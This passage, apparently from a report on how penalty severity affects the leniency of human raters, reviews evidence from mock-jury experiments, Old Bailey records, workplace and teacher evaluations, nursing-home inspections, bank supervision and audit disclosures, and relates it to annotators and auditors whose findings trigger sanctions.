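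An earlier working paper, *The Fall of Capital Punishment and the Rise of Prisons*, also examined a third change, the abolition of transportation in 1853. It found that milder penalties generally made juries harsher, and that the end of the death penalty had the clearest effect.

### Experiments that change only the penalty

In a laboratory, researchers can show everyone the same evidence and vary the penalty at random. Kerr (1978) gave mock jurors a homicide case with one of three charges (manslaughter, second-degree murder or first-degree murder). The penalty was either mild, from 1 to 20 years, or severe, from 25 years to life or death. Teitcher reports that the severe penalty reduced convictions for manslaughter and first-degree murder, but only at the "marginal" level of p < 0.10. Convictions for second-degree murder were slightly higher under the severe penalty.

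Kerr's jurors also appeared to demand more proof when the penalty was severe. *A Re-examination of the Acquittal Biasing Effect of Offence Seriousness* (Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson, 2018) calls this increase in the threshold significant but notes that Kerr measured it indirectly. The threshold rule would predict this combination of results, because a higher threshold changes the verdict only for jurors whose belief in guilt lies between the old cut-off and the new one.

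Freedman, Krismer and colleagues (1994), in *Severity of Penalty, Seriousness of the Charge, and Mock Jurors' Verdicts*, found no sign that harsher penalties made people less likely to vote guilty, even though the penalties ranged from a few years in prison to life. Teitcher notes that the mock jurors rated harsh sentences for the lesser crimes as too severe, which shows that they had not simply overlooked the penalties.

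The abstract describes four experiments, Lundrigan and colleagues count seven, and Teitcher counts nine with more than a thousand adults, but all three report the same result. Davis and colleagues in 1977 and Nedermeier, Horowitz and Kerr in 1999 let mock jurors deliberate, and also found that the penalty made no difference to convictions.

Freedman and colleagues concluded that neither the charge nor the penalty matters as long as the law requires the same amount of evidence. This is a fair criticism of studies comparing murder with manslaughter, because murder requires proof of a more culpable state of mind and jurors who acquit may be following the law. The criticism does not explain the drop in convictions that Kerr found when only the penalty changed, though that drop was small enough to be due to chance.

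Teitcher's thesis tested whether people need to be more certain of guilt to convict when the penalty is harsher. In the first experiment, 102 people recruited online read about a theft or about the same theft with an added charge of involuntary manslaughter. They were not told the penalty but expected a harsher sentence for manslaughter. Even so, the thresholds for conviction, inferred from their verdicts and estimates of guilt, did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, some of the 297 participants were also told the penalty, such as 2 to 6 years or 7 to 20 years. Again, the thresholds did not differ significantly.

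The estimated thresholds in the first experiment were 69% and 75%, with overlapping intervals, but a true difference of that size would still matter. In the worked example with d′ = 2, raising the threshold from 69% to 75% would cut recorded breaches from about 107 to 91 per 1,000 cases. Teitcher's results make a jump to 91% look unlikely for penalties measured in years, but they don't rule out a smaller increase that would noticeably change the number of breaches recorded in a busy scheme.

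### Experiments that change the charge

Many other experiments vary the seriousness of the offence and leave jurors to infer the penalty. Because the offence and the penalty change together, these studies are weaker evidence that severe penalties make jurors more lenient. Lundrigan and colleagues reviewed the findings and judged them mixed. Several studies found more acquittals for more serious charges. Others found no difference, including a 2004 study by Simon, Snow and Read that compared a simple theft with a theft that led to someone's death.

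Their own experiment used 118 employees of a large British company. Everyone read about the same violent incident, but the charge was either common assault or attempted murder. When the researchers asked how sure a juror should be before convicting, the average answers were almost identical, 82.3% for assault and 82.1% for attempted murder. But participants thought the defendant was less likely to have committed attempted murder (65%) than assault (75%).

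Lundrigan and colleagues infer that the seriousness of a charge affects how jurors view the evidence, but not their threshold for convicting. If so, a rater may sincerely believe a softened finding, and a written threshold would not help. A simpler explanation is that the participants read the case correctly. Attempted murder, unlike common assault, requires an intention to kill, so the same punches are weaker evidence of it.

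Offering jurors a milder verdict has a much larger effect. Neil Vidmar's 1972 experiment imitated a real murder trial and varied the verdicts available. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* reports that 46% of jurors chose first-degree murder when the only alternative was acquittal, and 8% did when they could also choose a lesser form of guilt. More than half acquitted when first-degree murder was the only guilty verdict, but few did when a moderate option was available.

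Koch and Devine found in 1999 that juries with a manslaughter option convicted more often overall than juries with only a murder charge, but only when nobody had defined reasonable doubt for them. Vidmar's jurors may have believed that manslaughter was the accurate verdict, so choosing a milder category is not always downgrading. But in both experiments, acquittals were more common when the milder category was missing. In Vidmar's experiment, first-degree murder verdicts were also more common, so removing a category can increase both full findings and acquittals.

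### When the verdict seems real

Kaplan and Krupa (1986), in *Severe Penalties Under the Control of Others Can Reduce Guilt Verdicts*, asked 215 psychology students to judge a fellow student accused of cheating in an exam. They varied the strength of the evidence, the range of penalties, and whether the participant or an authority would choose the penalty. They also told some participants that the verdict was real and binding, and others that it was part of a simulation.

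The students convicted least often when they believed the case was real and an authority, rather than the students themselves, controlled a severe penalty. Overall, though, students who believed the case was real convicted more often and felt surer of the defendant's guilt than those who knew it was simulated.

Of the experiments here, this one most closely matches the situation of an annotator or auditor whose finding triggers a sanction that somebody else decides. The study was small, with about 13 students per combination if the researchers crossed all four factors evenly. The case also concerned a fellow student, so some of the leniency may reflect sympathy for a peer that would be weaker for a stranger.

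Harsher penalties can make jurors more or less likely to convict, depending on their politics. In an experiment with a videotaped re-enactment of a trial, people with civil-libertarian views convicted less often as the penalty became harsher. Those high in legal authoritarianism, who tend to put trust in the prosecution ahead of concern for the rights of the accused, convicted more often. An experiment with equal numbers of both could show no average effect even though the penalty had influenced nearly everyone. A labelling team recruited from one profession or political background could become either more lenient or stricter as penalties increase.

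### Why the archive and the laboratory differ

Extreme penalties probably produce more leniency than milder ones, but they do not seem to be necessary for it. If the gap in severity between death and a few more years in prison explains the difference, experiments should find leniency when the penalty is death or life imprisonment and little or none below that. Lundrigan and colleagues favour this explanation, noting that the experiments in which seriousness changed verdicts all used homicide charges. But Freedman and colleagues included life sentences and found no effect, and Old Bailey juries seem to have convicted more often when prison replaced transportation, although neither penalty was death.

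Mock jurors also know that nobody will be punished. If this knowledge affects their verdicts, the same person reading the same case should become more lenient only after learning that someone will act on the verdict. Kaplan and Krupa found this pattern, and the Old Bailey results are consistent with it. If this explanation is right, a pilot study in which annotators rate test cases without consequences will underestimate how much they soften their findings once the penalties are real.

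Experiments with small samples can miss a modest effect. Lundrigan's participants convicted 62% of the time for assault and 52% for attempted murder, a difference the researchers rightly reported as not significant. But with about 56 verdicts in each group, the true conviction rate for the graver charge could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 percentage points lower to 8 points higher. An experiment would need around 1,300 mock jurors to have an 80% chance of detecting the Old Bailey's average effect of 7.6 points, and about 150 for a 22-point effect like the one for violent crime. A large effect for ordinary prison terms is therefore already unlikely, but if chance alone explains the null results, larger experiments should find a small one.

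Severe crimes may push jurors towards conviction, through anger or fear of freeing a dangerous person. In a 2014 Dutch study that Lundrigan and colleagues cite, people accepted fewer wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction when the crime was more serious. If severe crimes make jurors harsher and severe penalties make them more lenient, the two effects should cancel when crime and penalty change together, and leniency should appear when only the penalty changes. The Old Bailey results fit this explanation, since Parliament changed the penalty and left the crime alone. Freedman's experiments and Teitcher's second one fit poorly, because they also varied the penalty separately and still found no effect.

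The choice of verdicts may also matter. About half of the extra full convictions at the Old Bailey replaced verdicts on a lesser charge. An experiment that offers only "guilty" and "not guilty" cannot detect jurors' shift to a lesser charge. If this explains why the results differ, the penalty should affect mock jurors' verdicts once they can choose a milder verdict that fits the evidence less well.

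These explanations can all be partly true. Real consequences and the chance to downgrade seem the most relevant to paid raters, who usually have both. The penalties they deal with are much closer to Teitcher's prison terms than to hanging, so the effects are probably smaller than the Old Bailey's. Hjalmarsson told Probable Causation that nobody yet knows how large a change in the penalty must be to affect juries today.

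### Prosecutors who change the charge

Modern juries see only the charges that prosecutors bring. American "three strikes" laws impose very long sentences on people with earlier serious convictions, and judges have little freedom to reduce them. According to Hjalmarsson, the economist David Bjerk found in *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty* (2005) that prosecutors were almost twice as likely to reduce a felony arrest to a misdemeanour charge when such a law would otherwise apply.

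A prosecutor who chooses a lesser charge is downgrading the offense with official permission. The prosecutor may have many legitimate reasons and, unlike a juror, does not swear to give a true verdict on the facts. But the effect on the record is much the same. A count of felony convictions will understate the conduct that the law was meant to punish, most of all among people facing the harshest sentences.

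Prosecutors' choices can also make jurors look more consistent than they are. If prosecutors remove the cases in which the penalty seems most disproportionate, juries have fewer occasions to soften a verdict. The same can happen in a company when supervisors settle awkward cases informally before a reviewer opens them. The reviewers' findings may then show no response to a harsher penalty because supervisors were already lenient in deciding which cases to send them.

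## What ratings of employees, teachers and trainees show

Every year, managers and school principals write ratings that can lead to someone losing a pay rise or a job. These penalties are much closer than prison to the consequences of an annotator's or auditor's judgement, and the raters know that somebody will act on what they write. Researchers can also ask the same manager for a second, confidential rating that nobody will act on and compare the two, which is never possible in real trials.

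### Ratings that count

In 1951 the psychologists Taylor and Wherry predicted that managers would rate staff more generously when the ratings decided pay or promotion than when they were used for research, feedback or training. Over the next four decades, about half of the studies that tested this prediction supported it. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, therefore pooled 22 studies that varied the purpose of the rating, with a total sample of 57,775.

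Ratings for administrative purposes were on average 0.25 standard deviations higher than ratings for research (95% interval 0.12 to 0.38). Jawahar and Williams emphasise a figure of 0.32, which includes a correction for random error in the ratings, but 0.25 is the difference in the ratings as recorded. If ratings follow a bell curve and research ratings put 10% of staff below a pass mark, administrative ratings would put about 6% below it.

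Three studies supplied 92% of the sample, and one of them, on naval appraisals, supplied more than half. The average gap, weighted by study size, was 0.40 with the naval study and 0.31 without it. Jawahar and Williams counted every study equally, which makes the result far less sensitive to any one of them. They calculated that it would take 528 unseen studies with no effect to bring the average down to almost nothing. However, 33 such studies would be enough to bring it down to 0.10.

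The effect also varies widely between studies, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular scheme. Chance explains only about 2% of this variation, and Jawahar and Williams estimate that true effects range from −0.46 to 1.11. One 1978 study of students rating their instructors found that administrative ratings were 0.40 standard deviations lower.

No newer meta-analysis seems to have replaced Jawahar and Williams's. In the literature review for a dissertation, *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, McNeal (2019) still took the size of the effect from it. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlated at 0.65 across 132 samples. Jawahar and Williams had assumed a reliability of 0.60 when they corrected their effect size. With the newer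 figure, their effect size of 0.32 would become 0.31.

### Real managers, real subordinates

Jawahar and Williams also compared groups of studies, using the corrected figures:

| Comparison | Gap in the first group | Gap in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and other field settings / laboratories | 0.41 (16 studies) | 0.09 (6 studies) |
| Raters from organisations / students | 0.50 (8 studies) | 0.22 (14 studies) |
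| Rating a subordinate / rating a superior | 0.40 (11 studies) | 0.09 (8 studies) |
| Watching the person live / on video | 0.41 (16 studies) | −0.04 (2 studies) |

The gap is widest when practising managers rate their own subordinates. This fits Kaplan and Krupa's results with mock jurors and is another reason to distrust a pilot study without real consequences.

The table has two weaknesses. Its first and last rows almost certainly cover the same 16 studies, because their sample sizes and results are identical. The first three differences are also statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the difference in advance. Jawahar and Williams did predict the direction each time, but all three differences would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

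The design of the form made no clear difference. The gap was 0.34 on ordinary graphic scales and 0.18 on forced-choice scales, which psychologists introduced to stop raters from deliberately inflating scores. It was 0.03 on scales that describe the behaviour each score stands for, but this is only tentative evidence that such scales help, because the figure comes from two studies with 360 people in total and has a very large margin of error.

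Evidence is mixed on whether administrative ratings, besides drifting upwards, also distinguish less well between people. One test is how well job-interview scores predict the ratings people later receive. In a 1994 meta-analysis that Jawahar and Williams describe, the correlation was 0.47 with research ratings and 0.36 with administrative ones, which suggests that the administrative ratings carried less information. Two mental-ability tests showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.57 for research ratings and 0.83 for administrative ones, although the administrative figure comes from only ten studies and 581 people.

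### Stakes without a measure of severity

These studies compare ratings that have consequences with ratings that have few or none. Because they do not compare mild consequences with harsh ones, they cannot isolate the effect of severity. The closest available comparison is between ratings used for one purpose and ratings used for several, such as tenure, salary and promotion. The gap was 0.31 for one purpose and 0.36 for several, a difference that chance could easily produce.

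Many of the consequences were also rewards, so a manager who inflated a rating may have been trying to get someone a pay rise rather than spare them a punishment.

Confidentiality further complicates the comparison. A manager who rates an employee only for a researcher never has to defend a low score to that employee, and the title of the large naval study describes it as a study of confidentiality. McNeal cites a 2005 experiment in which raters were more lenient when they knew they would have to give the feedback face to face. Part of the average gap may therefore come from raters wanting to avoid an awkward conversation. An auditor who presents findings to a client would have that motive, but an annotator who never meets the person behind a post would not.

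McNeal also reports contrary evidence from a 1998 study by Tziner and colleagues, in which raters who believed their ratings would affect important decisions were less lenient than those who thought the exercise inconsequential. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, and conscientious managers may both take appraisals seriously and rate strictly. But people who think a form is pointless may also tick "good" for everyone to finish quickly. If so, ratings might be most honest when their consequences are real but modest.

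Differences in raters' general leniency are larger than any of these effects. McNeal describes a 1995 analysis of ratings of police sergeants, patrol officers and nurses in which over a quarter of the variance came from how lenient the individual rater was. That implies that raters typically differ by at least half a standard deviation, about twice the average effect of the rating's purpose. If a company raises a penalty and changes its reviewers in the same month, the change of reviewers could easily hide the penalty's effect or be mistaken for it.

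### The same teachers, rated twice

In *Assessing Principals' Assessments*, Grissom and Loeb (2017) obtained two ratings of each teacher from the same principal. In spring 2012, they interviewed 98 principals in Miami-Dade County and asked each to rate three or four specific teachers confidentially, from 1 (very ineffective) to 6 (very effective). They chose the teachers so that about half had below-average results with their pupils. At the end of the school year, the principals also completed the district's official evaluation, which scored teachers from 1 to 4 and could affect whether they kept their jobs.

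In the interviews, principals gave 15% of the teachers a 3 or less for overall classroom teaching, and 29% a 3 or less for their contribution outside the classroom. In the official evaluations, only 2.9% of teachers in the whole district received a 1 or 2 on *any* of the seven standards that principals scored. The two groups of teachers differ, so the fairer comparison follows individual teachers from one rating to the other:

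| Confidential rating of classroom teaching | Teachers | Average official score (3 = effective) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 39 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 71 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 120 | 3.60 |
| 6 | 94 | 3.77 |

Even teachers whom principals privately called very ineffective received official ratings of "effective" on average. Thirteen teachers had private ratings of 1 or 2 for their work both inside and outside the classroom, but their official ratings averaged 3.2.

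Some of this gap may have causes other than the stakes. The two forms covered different things, and a principal may give a 2 more readily on a six-point scale than on a four-point one. It was also the first year Florida required high-stakes evaluation of all teachers, so principals were still learning the system. Like most of the earlier research, the study compares some stakes with almost none and does not show whether a milder threat would have produced more honest scores.

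### What the inflated scores still reveal

Despite the inflation, the official scores kept most of their information. Grissom and Loeb compared both sets of ratings with each teacher's *value added*, an estimate of how much the teacher raised pupils' test scores. Value added can serve as a standard for checking the ratings, but it covers only one part of the job. For reading, it correlated at 0.22 with both the confidential and the official ratings. For maths, it correlated at 0.42 with the confidential ratings and 0.31 with the official ones on the measure that allows a teacher's performance to change over the years. On a simpler measure that used only that year's results, the official ratings had the higher correlation (0.27 against 0.18).

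On the standard for delivering lessons, the principals gave 48% of teachers a 3 and 51% a 4, and the 3s tended to go to the weaker teachers. Someone who knew this could read a 3 as a mild warning. The principals had mostly lowered their threshold for giving high ratings, while still discriminating between stronger and weaker teachers.

That conclusion holds across the whole scale, but it may fail at the bottom, where a penalty would apply. Among teachers whom principals confidentially rated 1, 2 or 3, each group averaged between 3.1 and 3.3 on the official form. The groups are small, but there is no sign that the official scores distinguished teachers the principal considered poor from those considered slightly below par. If a labelling scheme lost the same distinction, most cases would keep their ranking, but serious breaches would be mixed with doubtful ones.

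The two sets of ratings also agreed less than they would have if principals had simply raised every official score by the same amount. They correlated at 0.55, while Grissom and Loeb calculate that two forms measuring the same thing would have correlated at 0.89. The forms asked different questions, which explains some of the gap, but principals were also more lenient with some teachers than with others. Black and Hispanic teachers received official scores about 0.3 standard deviations lower than their confidential ratings predicted. After adjustment for test results and differences between schools, the estimate for Black teachers was still negative but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.19), and the researchers treat it as inconclusive. If it is real, the leniency was unequal, and correcting every score by the same amount would not remove the unfairness.

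### After the reforms

In 2009 the education group The New Teacher Project reported that most of the school districts it studied rated fewer than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory, although 81% of administrators could name an ineffective teacher in their school. Many states then replaced simple checklists with systems that had more categories, more classroom observation and heavier consequences. Kraft and Gilmour (2017), in *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, collected ratings from the new systems in 24 states. On average, 0.48% of teachers received the lowest rating, and only Maryland and New Mexico gave it to more than 1%.

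In most states, about 95% of teachers are still rated effective or better, which Dee, James and Wyckoff (2021) find strikingly similar to the 2009 results. Adopting stricter rules was therefore not enough to put many teachers in the bottom category. This does not show that heavier consequences made raters more lenient, because the share of unsatisfactory ratings was already below 1%, leaving it almost no room to fall, and the reforms changed several things at once. Some of the new rules may also never have taken full effect. Dee, James and Wyckoff cite a study by the research organisation RAND that found incomplete implementation in the districts and charter-school groups it examined.

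Education Next's *Why Reforming Teacher Evaluation Has — and Hasn’t — Succeeded* contains the more favourable argument that the old systems mostly offered a choice between proficient and not proficient, while the new ones at least distinguish good teachers from excellent ones. Kraft and Gilmour's figures support this. The share of teachers rated above proficient ranged from 6% in Georgia to 62% in Tennessee, and more teachers than before were rated below proficient. New Mexico rated 28.7% of its teachers below proficient, so a high-stakes system can produce many low ratings. Kraft and Gilmour cite work suggesting that fewer teachers reach proficient when a system gives more weight to test results, which principals cannot adjust.

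They also studied one large urban district in the north-east, where they asked principals and other evaluators what share of their school's teachers were really below proficient, and what share would receive such a rating. They then compared the answers with the official ratings:

| Share of teachers below proficient | 2012/13 | 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|
| In the evaluators' own judgement | 27.1% | 19.1% |
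| Predicted official ratings | 23.6% | 13.0% |
| Actual official ratings | 6.6% | 6.3% |

In the first year the evaluators held back far more than they had expected to, foreseeing only 3.5 points of the 20.5-point gap. Two years later they foresaw about half of a smaller gap. This suggests that raters' own forecasts are an unreliable guide to how they will behave once penalties start. The survey cannot show whether the evaluators' private judgements were right. It also cannot show whether they distinguished less well between stronger and weaker teachers, because they estimated percentages for a school instead of rating teachers one by one.

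The district also allows a cleaner comparison, because evaluators rated teachers on the same four-category scale midway through the year and again at the end, when the stakes were higher. They gave "needs improvement" twice as often at mid-year as at the end. Some teachers will have improved in between, but Kraft and Gilmour concluded from interviews that the stakes were the main reason for the difference. Evaluators gave "unsatisfactory", the harshest rating, at similar rates both times. This is only weak evidence against the idea that leniency grows with the severity of the penalty, because so few teachers received that rating.

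### Pity, paperwork and proof

Kraft and Gilmour interviewed 24 principals in the district about why they gave so few low ratings. Fourteen cited lack of time, the most common reason. A rating below proficient committed the principal to a detailed improvement plan and two to four unannounced observations. One elementary school principal admitted giving "proficient" in areas that deserved less: "I did it because I couldn't tackle that many teachers at the same time."

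Doubts about the evidence contributed to the problem, as several principals questioned whether a few classroom visits could justify a low rating. An administrator in another district, whom Education Week (2017) interviewed, had 32 evaluations to submit by June and said that without documentation "you'd err on the side of effective". Such a rater may be lenient because they require strong evidence for a low rating and have little, whereas the principal who ran out of time knew the teacher was weak and still softened the finding.

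Six of the 24 principals interviewed said it was hard to tell a teacher that their work was not good enough. One new high school principal found it harsh to watch someone leave after losing a job they had wanted. Yet none of the 24 said they had inflated a rating to avoid such a conversation or to protect someone from dismissal. Being squeamish is harder to admit than being busy, so the interviews probably understate pity as a motive.

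Other principals considered the effect on their school. Two feared that the district would replace a dismissed teacher with a worse one from its pool of tenured staff without a post. Another avoided giving a teacher a negative evaluation because she had agreed to leave. Her departure solved the school's problem, as a low rating is supposed to do, but her next employer would find no sign of the problem in her file.

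In the threshold formula, pity and the extra work a penalty creates for the rater both raise C_TP, the cost of correctly penalising someone, but they call for different remedies. If a low rating led to a warning instead of dismissal but still required four observations and an improvement plan, a principal who felt sorry for teachers might record more low ratings, while one who was short of time would not.

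### Beginners and trainees

In medical and nursing education, "failure to fail" means passing a trainee whom the supervisor judges unfit to practise. A fail can end a trainee's career before it begins, so pity is an obvious motive. It can also leave the supervisor with extra paperwork, further training to arrange and an appeal to defend, and a supervisor who has watched someone for only a few weeks may not trust their own evidence. Of these motives, only pity depends directly on how hard the penalty falls on the trainee. But an unfit nurse endangers patients, which raises C_FN and should make supervisors stricter. A survey of whether supervisors have *ever* passed someone unfit cannot separate the motives, and it counts one lapse in twenty years the same as one every term.

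Principals also seem to go easy on new teachers, who are in a similar position. Some told Kraft and Gilmour that they gave first-year teachers the benefit of the doubt because these teachers were still learning and more willing to accept advice. One middle school principal would rate a promising teacher proficient rather than risk losing them. Such leniency reflects concern for the teacher's career, but also a prediction that the teacher will improve, which a rating of the past year's work is not supposed to include.

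Grissom and Loeb found the same tendency in Miami. Teachers with less than two years' experience scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on the official evaluation than their principals' confidential ratings predicted, although the estimate shrinks and loses statistical significance after adjusting for differences between schools and principals. This is the study's closest test of severity, because beginners had the least job protection and so were most threatened by a low score. But teachers with two years' experience could not have tenure either, and their official scores showed no such gap. Florida had also just abolished tenure for new hires, so principals may have been reacting to the new law rather than to inexperience.

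## What audits and inspections show

Miami's principals gave two ratings of the same teacher, but nobody could be certain which was right. Inspections can sometimes be checked better, because a second inspector visits the same site or a later event reveals what the first inspector missed. Their penalties also follow more fixed rules, which attach a consequence to the severity grade the inspector gives each recorded deficiency.

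### How a grade becomes a fine

American nursing homes show this route clearly. State inspectors visit every home that takes money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, at least once every 15 months. They work under contract to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for both programmes. If a home fails one of about 200 standards, the inspectors record a deficiency and grade it from A to L, depending on how serious the harm is and how many residents it affects. The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the consequences in 2007:

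| Severity | Grades | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for minimal harm | A–C | The home still counts as compliant |
| Potential for more than minimal harm | D–F | The home must plan a correction; sanctions are possible but unusual |
| Actual harm | G–I | A fine of up to $3,000 a day or $10,000 per instance, a stop on payments for new residents, a temporary manager, or a combination |
| Immediate jeopardy (death or serious injury, or a risk of either) | J–L | A temporary manager, expulsion from the programmes, or both; fines of up to $10,000 a day are also possible |

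The grade is the easiest part of this process to soften. A pressure sore is visible and usually appears in the home's own records, so an inspector takes a risk by leaving it out, but whether it amounts to "actual harm" is a matter of judgement. CMS guidance excludes from that category practices that have caused only "limited consequence to the resident", and one state director told GAO it was unclear whether this exclusion covered dehydration that a hospital had reversed. An inspector can therefore describe the problem accurately, grade it D instead of G, and spare the home a return visit and probably a fine.

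Supervisors are also less likely to question a mild grade. According to GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009), state agencies gave reports of immediate jeopardy about three rounds of review on average, and reports graded D to F about two. In 26 states, no central staff reviewed the D-to-F reports at all. The reviews mostly tested whether the evidence supported the deficiencies inspectors cited, so inspectors had to defend harsh grades but often not mild ones.

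### The second visit

Federal inspectors re-inspect some nursing homes soon after the state team leaves. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) analysed 976 of these repeat inspections from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. In about 15% of them, the federal team found at least one deficiency graded G or higher that the state team should have recorded but had not. In about 70%, it found at least one missed deficiency graded D to F.

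A home can get worse between two visits, so the federal inspectors had to judge whether the evidence had been available to the state team. CMS later also required that the second visit happen within 10 to 30 working days and that the federal team examine at least half of the same residents. These precautions make the comparison fairly good, but the 15% is not an estimate for all inspections, because CMS chose many of the homes due to concerns about them or about the state team.

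The federal findings are also an imperfect benchmark. The inspectors worked for the CMS regional offices, which imposed the sanctions, so they knew what a G rating would lead to. If they softened some findings too, the comparison understates the problem.

Most of these figures count deficiencies that the state team left out, because CMS did not require federal inspectors to assess differences in grading until October 2008. GAO searched the federal inspectors' optional comments for problems that the state team had recorded but graded too low. Including the cases it could confirm raised the share of visits with an understated serious deficiency only from about 15% to about 16%.

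An earlier GAO review suggests that grading was a bigger problem than this. In 2003, GAO read 76 state inspection reports on homes with a history of harming residents. In 39% of them, inspectors had documented problems that GAO thought they should have classified as actual harm, but graded them lower. The inspectors' own descriptions were enough to show this without revisiting the homes. The rate was probably lower elsewhere, because the sample came from some of the worst homes, where there was more harm to misgrade.

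### What the inspectors blamed

In 2008 GAO surveyed nursing home inspectors and the directors of state inspection agencies, and 2,340 inspectors and 50 directors replied. 46% of the inspectors said that weaknesses in the inspection method, such as too many tasks, at least sometimes led to missed or wrongly identified deficiencies. 44% of the directors said that confusion over the definition of actual harm at least sometimes contributed to understatement of deficiencies.

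Workload affected citations in two ways. A rushed or inexperienced team may never notice a problem, which is poor discrimination rather than softening. Inspectors also have a motive to avoid serious grades, which require a return visit and often lead to a dispute with the home. About 16% of inspectors said their workload influenced what they cited, and one wrote that serious grades were frequently "not cited [due to a] lack [of] staff time". The same motive led some school principals to rate weak teachers as proficient.

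Some inspectors described unwritten rules against recording what they found. About 12% said their agency let homes correct a deficiency without a citation, 9% said it discouraged citing certain deficiencies, and just under 8% said it discouraged grades above a certain level. Only four directors acknowledged any such practice. The directors had a reason to deny it, but some inspectors may have mistaken ordinary corrections to their findings for a policy. One official explained that when supervisors deleted or downgraded findings, inspectors sometimes took the changes as an instruction and stopped recording similar problems.

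Twelve state agency directors reported pressure from nursing homes, the industry or legislators, and seven of them said it at least sometimes led inspectors to understate deficiencies. In one state, industry groups threatened to block the director's appointment if the number of deficiencies graded G or higher rose. Penalties were probably much of the reason the industry complained, but the inspectors were responding to a threat against their agency, which could sway even an inspector who thought the fine was fair.

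GAO said it could not meaningfully rank these causes. Still, staffing seems to explain the differences between states better than the severity of the federal rules does. The federal sanctions were available in every state, yet federal inspectors found missed serious deficiencies on at least a quarter of their visits in nine states and on none in seven others. Those nine states had more inspector vacancies than the ten states with the lowest rates (24% against 12%) and more staff with under two years' experience (38% against 25%). The comparison is limited by the small number of visits per state (only 12 in New Mexico, for example) and by differences in how states used the sanctions.

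Inspectors also missed many deficiencies graded D to F. These seldom led to a sanction, so fear of the penalty cannot explain most of the omissions. Because there were probably far more minor problems to miss, the figures do not show that inspectors overlooked a larger share of them than of serious ones.

### When the penalty became harsher

In January 2000 CMS extended its "immediate sanctions" policy to isolated cases of actual harm, which are graded G. State agencies now had to refer a nursing home for sanctions if it received a G or higher on successive inspections, which inspectors call a "double G". The number of G grades nationwide fell 23%, from about 10,000 in 1999 to 7,700 in 2000. GAO thought some states might have avoided giving grades that would lead to enforcement, and CMS officials acknowledged that this was possible.

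Of the nursing home evidence, this comparison comes closest to testing the effect of severity, because the penalty changed while the definition of harm stayed the same. But it covers only two years and has no control group. Homes may have taken better care of residents to avoid the new sanctions, or the number of G grades may already have been falling. Inspectors could also have been reacting to the extra work and disputes that sanctions bring.

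Better care may not explain the whole drop. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) looked at five large states where serious deficiencies had declined significantly. Federal inspectors found serious deficiencies that state teams had missed on 8% to 33% of second visits, depending on the state. California officials attributed part of their state's decline to confusing federal guidance about what counted as actual harm. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from state teams under-recording serious deficiencies, though unclear rules could have caused this as easily as the penalty.

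A better test would compare homes that already had a G with similar homes that did not. Another G would trigger the new sanctions only for the first group, so if inspectors were softening their grades, Gs should fall more in that group. Deterrence could produce the same pattern, so the comparison would also need second visits to both groups.

The policy also stopped counting earlier grades towards a double G once a routine inspection found nothing graded G or higher. One Michigan home received a G in January 2000, none at its routine inspection in February, and another in November. Because of the February result, the two findings of harm did not trigger immediate sanctions. An inspector who softens a grade under such a rule spares the home a penalty for both the new breach and the old one.

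In practice, the sanctions were milder than the rules suggest. GAO reviewed 63 homes with histories of serious problems and found that the median daily fine for problems short of immediate jeopardy was $350 in 2003 to 2005, against a maximum of $3,000. A CMS official said the agency hesitated to impose higher fines partly because they might bankrupt some homes. Officials also avoided expelling homes because moving could traumatise residents. These officials, whose job was to set the penalty, softened it but left the finding of harm on the record.

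The penalty may explain part of the drop in 2000, but these reports don't separate the effect of its severity from that of the work and conflict that came with it. Workload, inexperience and unclear rules are better supported explanations for the omissions as a whole.

### Federal and state bank supervisors

By law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks. Both rate a bank's soundness on the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5, and a poor rating can lead to closer supervision and restrictions on what the bank may do. Because the turns follow a set schedule, differences between federal and state ratings are unlikely to come from the banks themselves.

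In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors reversed some of these downgrades at their next examination. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital when federal supervisors were in charge.

The economists found that bank failures were more common where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. This suggests that some of the leniency was a mistake, though a tougher rating is not necessarily more accurate. The evidence is weaker than a re-inspection would be, because a struggling local economy could cause both lenient ratings and failures.

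The severity of the penalty alone cannot explain the difference, because both supervisors used the same scale and the same bank faced the consequences, but the supervisors may have weighed those consequences differently. The economists found that state supervisors gave more weight to local economic conditions, as one would expect if they worried about restricting a bank that local businesses relied on. In the threshold formula, such a worry raises C_TP. The economists also found that differences in resources played some role, but found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The comparison shows that two authorities can respond differently to the same penalties, but not how either would respond to harsher ones.

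### Weaknesses that companies must disclose

In company audits, as in nursing homes, a small difference in how a problem is graded has a large consequence, because the penalty can be publicity. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American public companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of their accounts, and requires auditors of the larger companies to give their own opinion of those controls. A problem is a "material weakness", which the company must disclose, if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will let a material error through. A less severe problem is a "significant deficiency", which the auditor reports to the company's audit committee but the company need not make public.

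Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to restate their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls, and checked what the companies had reported about those controls at the time. Only a minority had disclosed a material weakness, and that share fell over the years.

Some of the others may not have known that anything was wrong, since a weakness is much easier to see after it has caused an error. Incentives seem to have mattered too. Companies that needed to raise outside money were less likely to disclose, which would fit a fear of how investors would react. So were companies that paid their auditors more for other services, which suggests that the auditors depended on their clients. These are correlations, and they don't show whether anyone recognised a material weakness and deliberately classified it as less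 serious.

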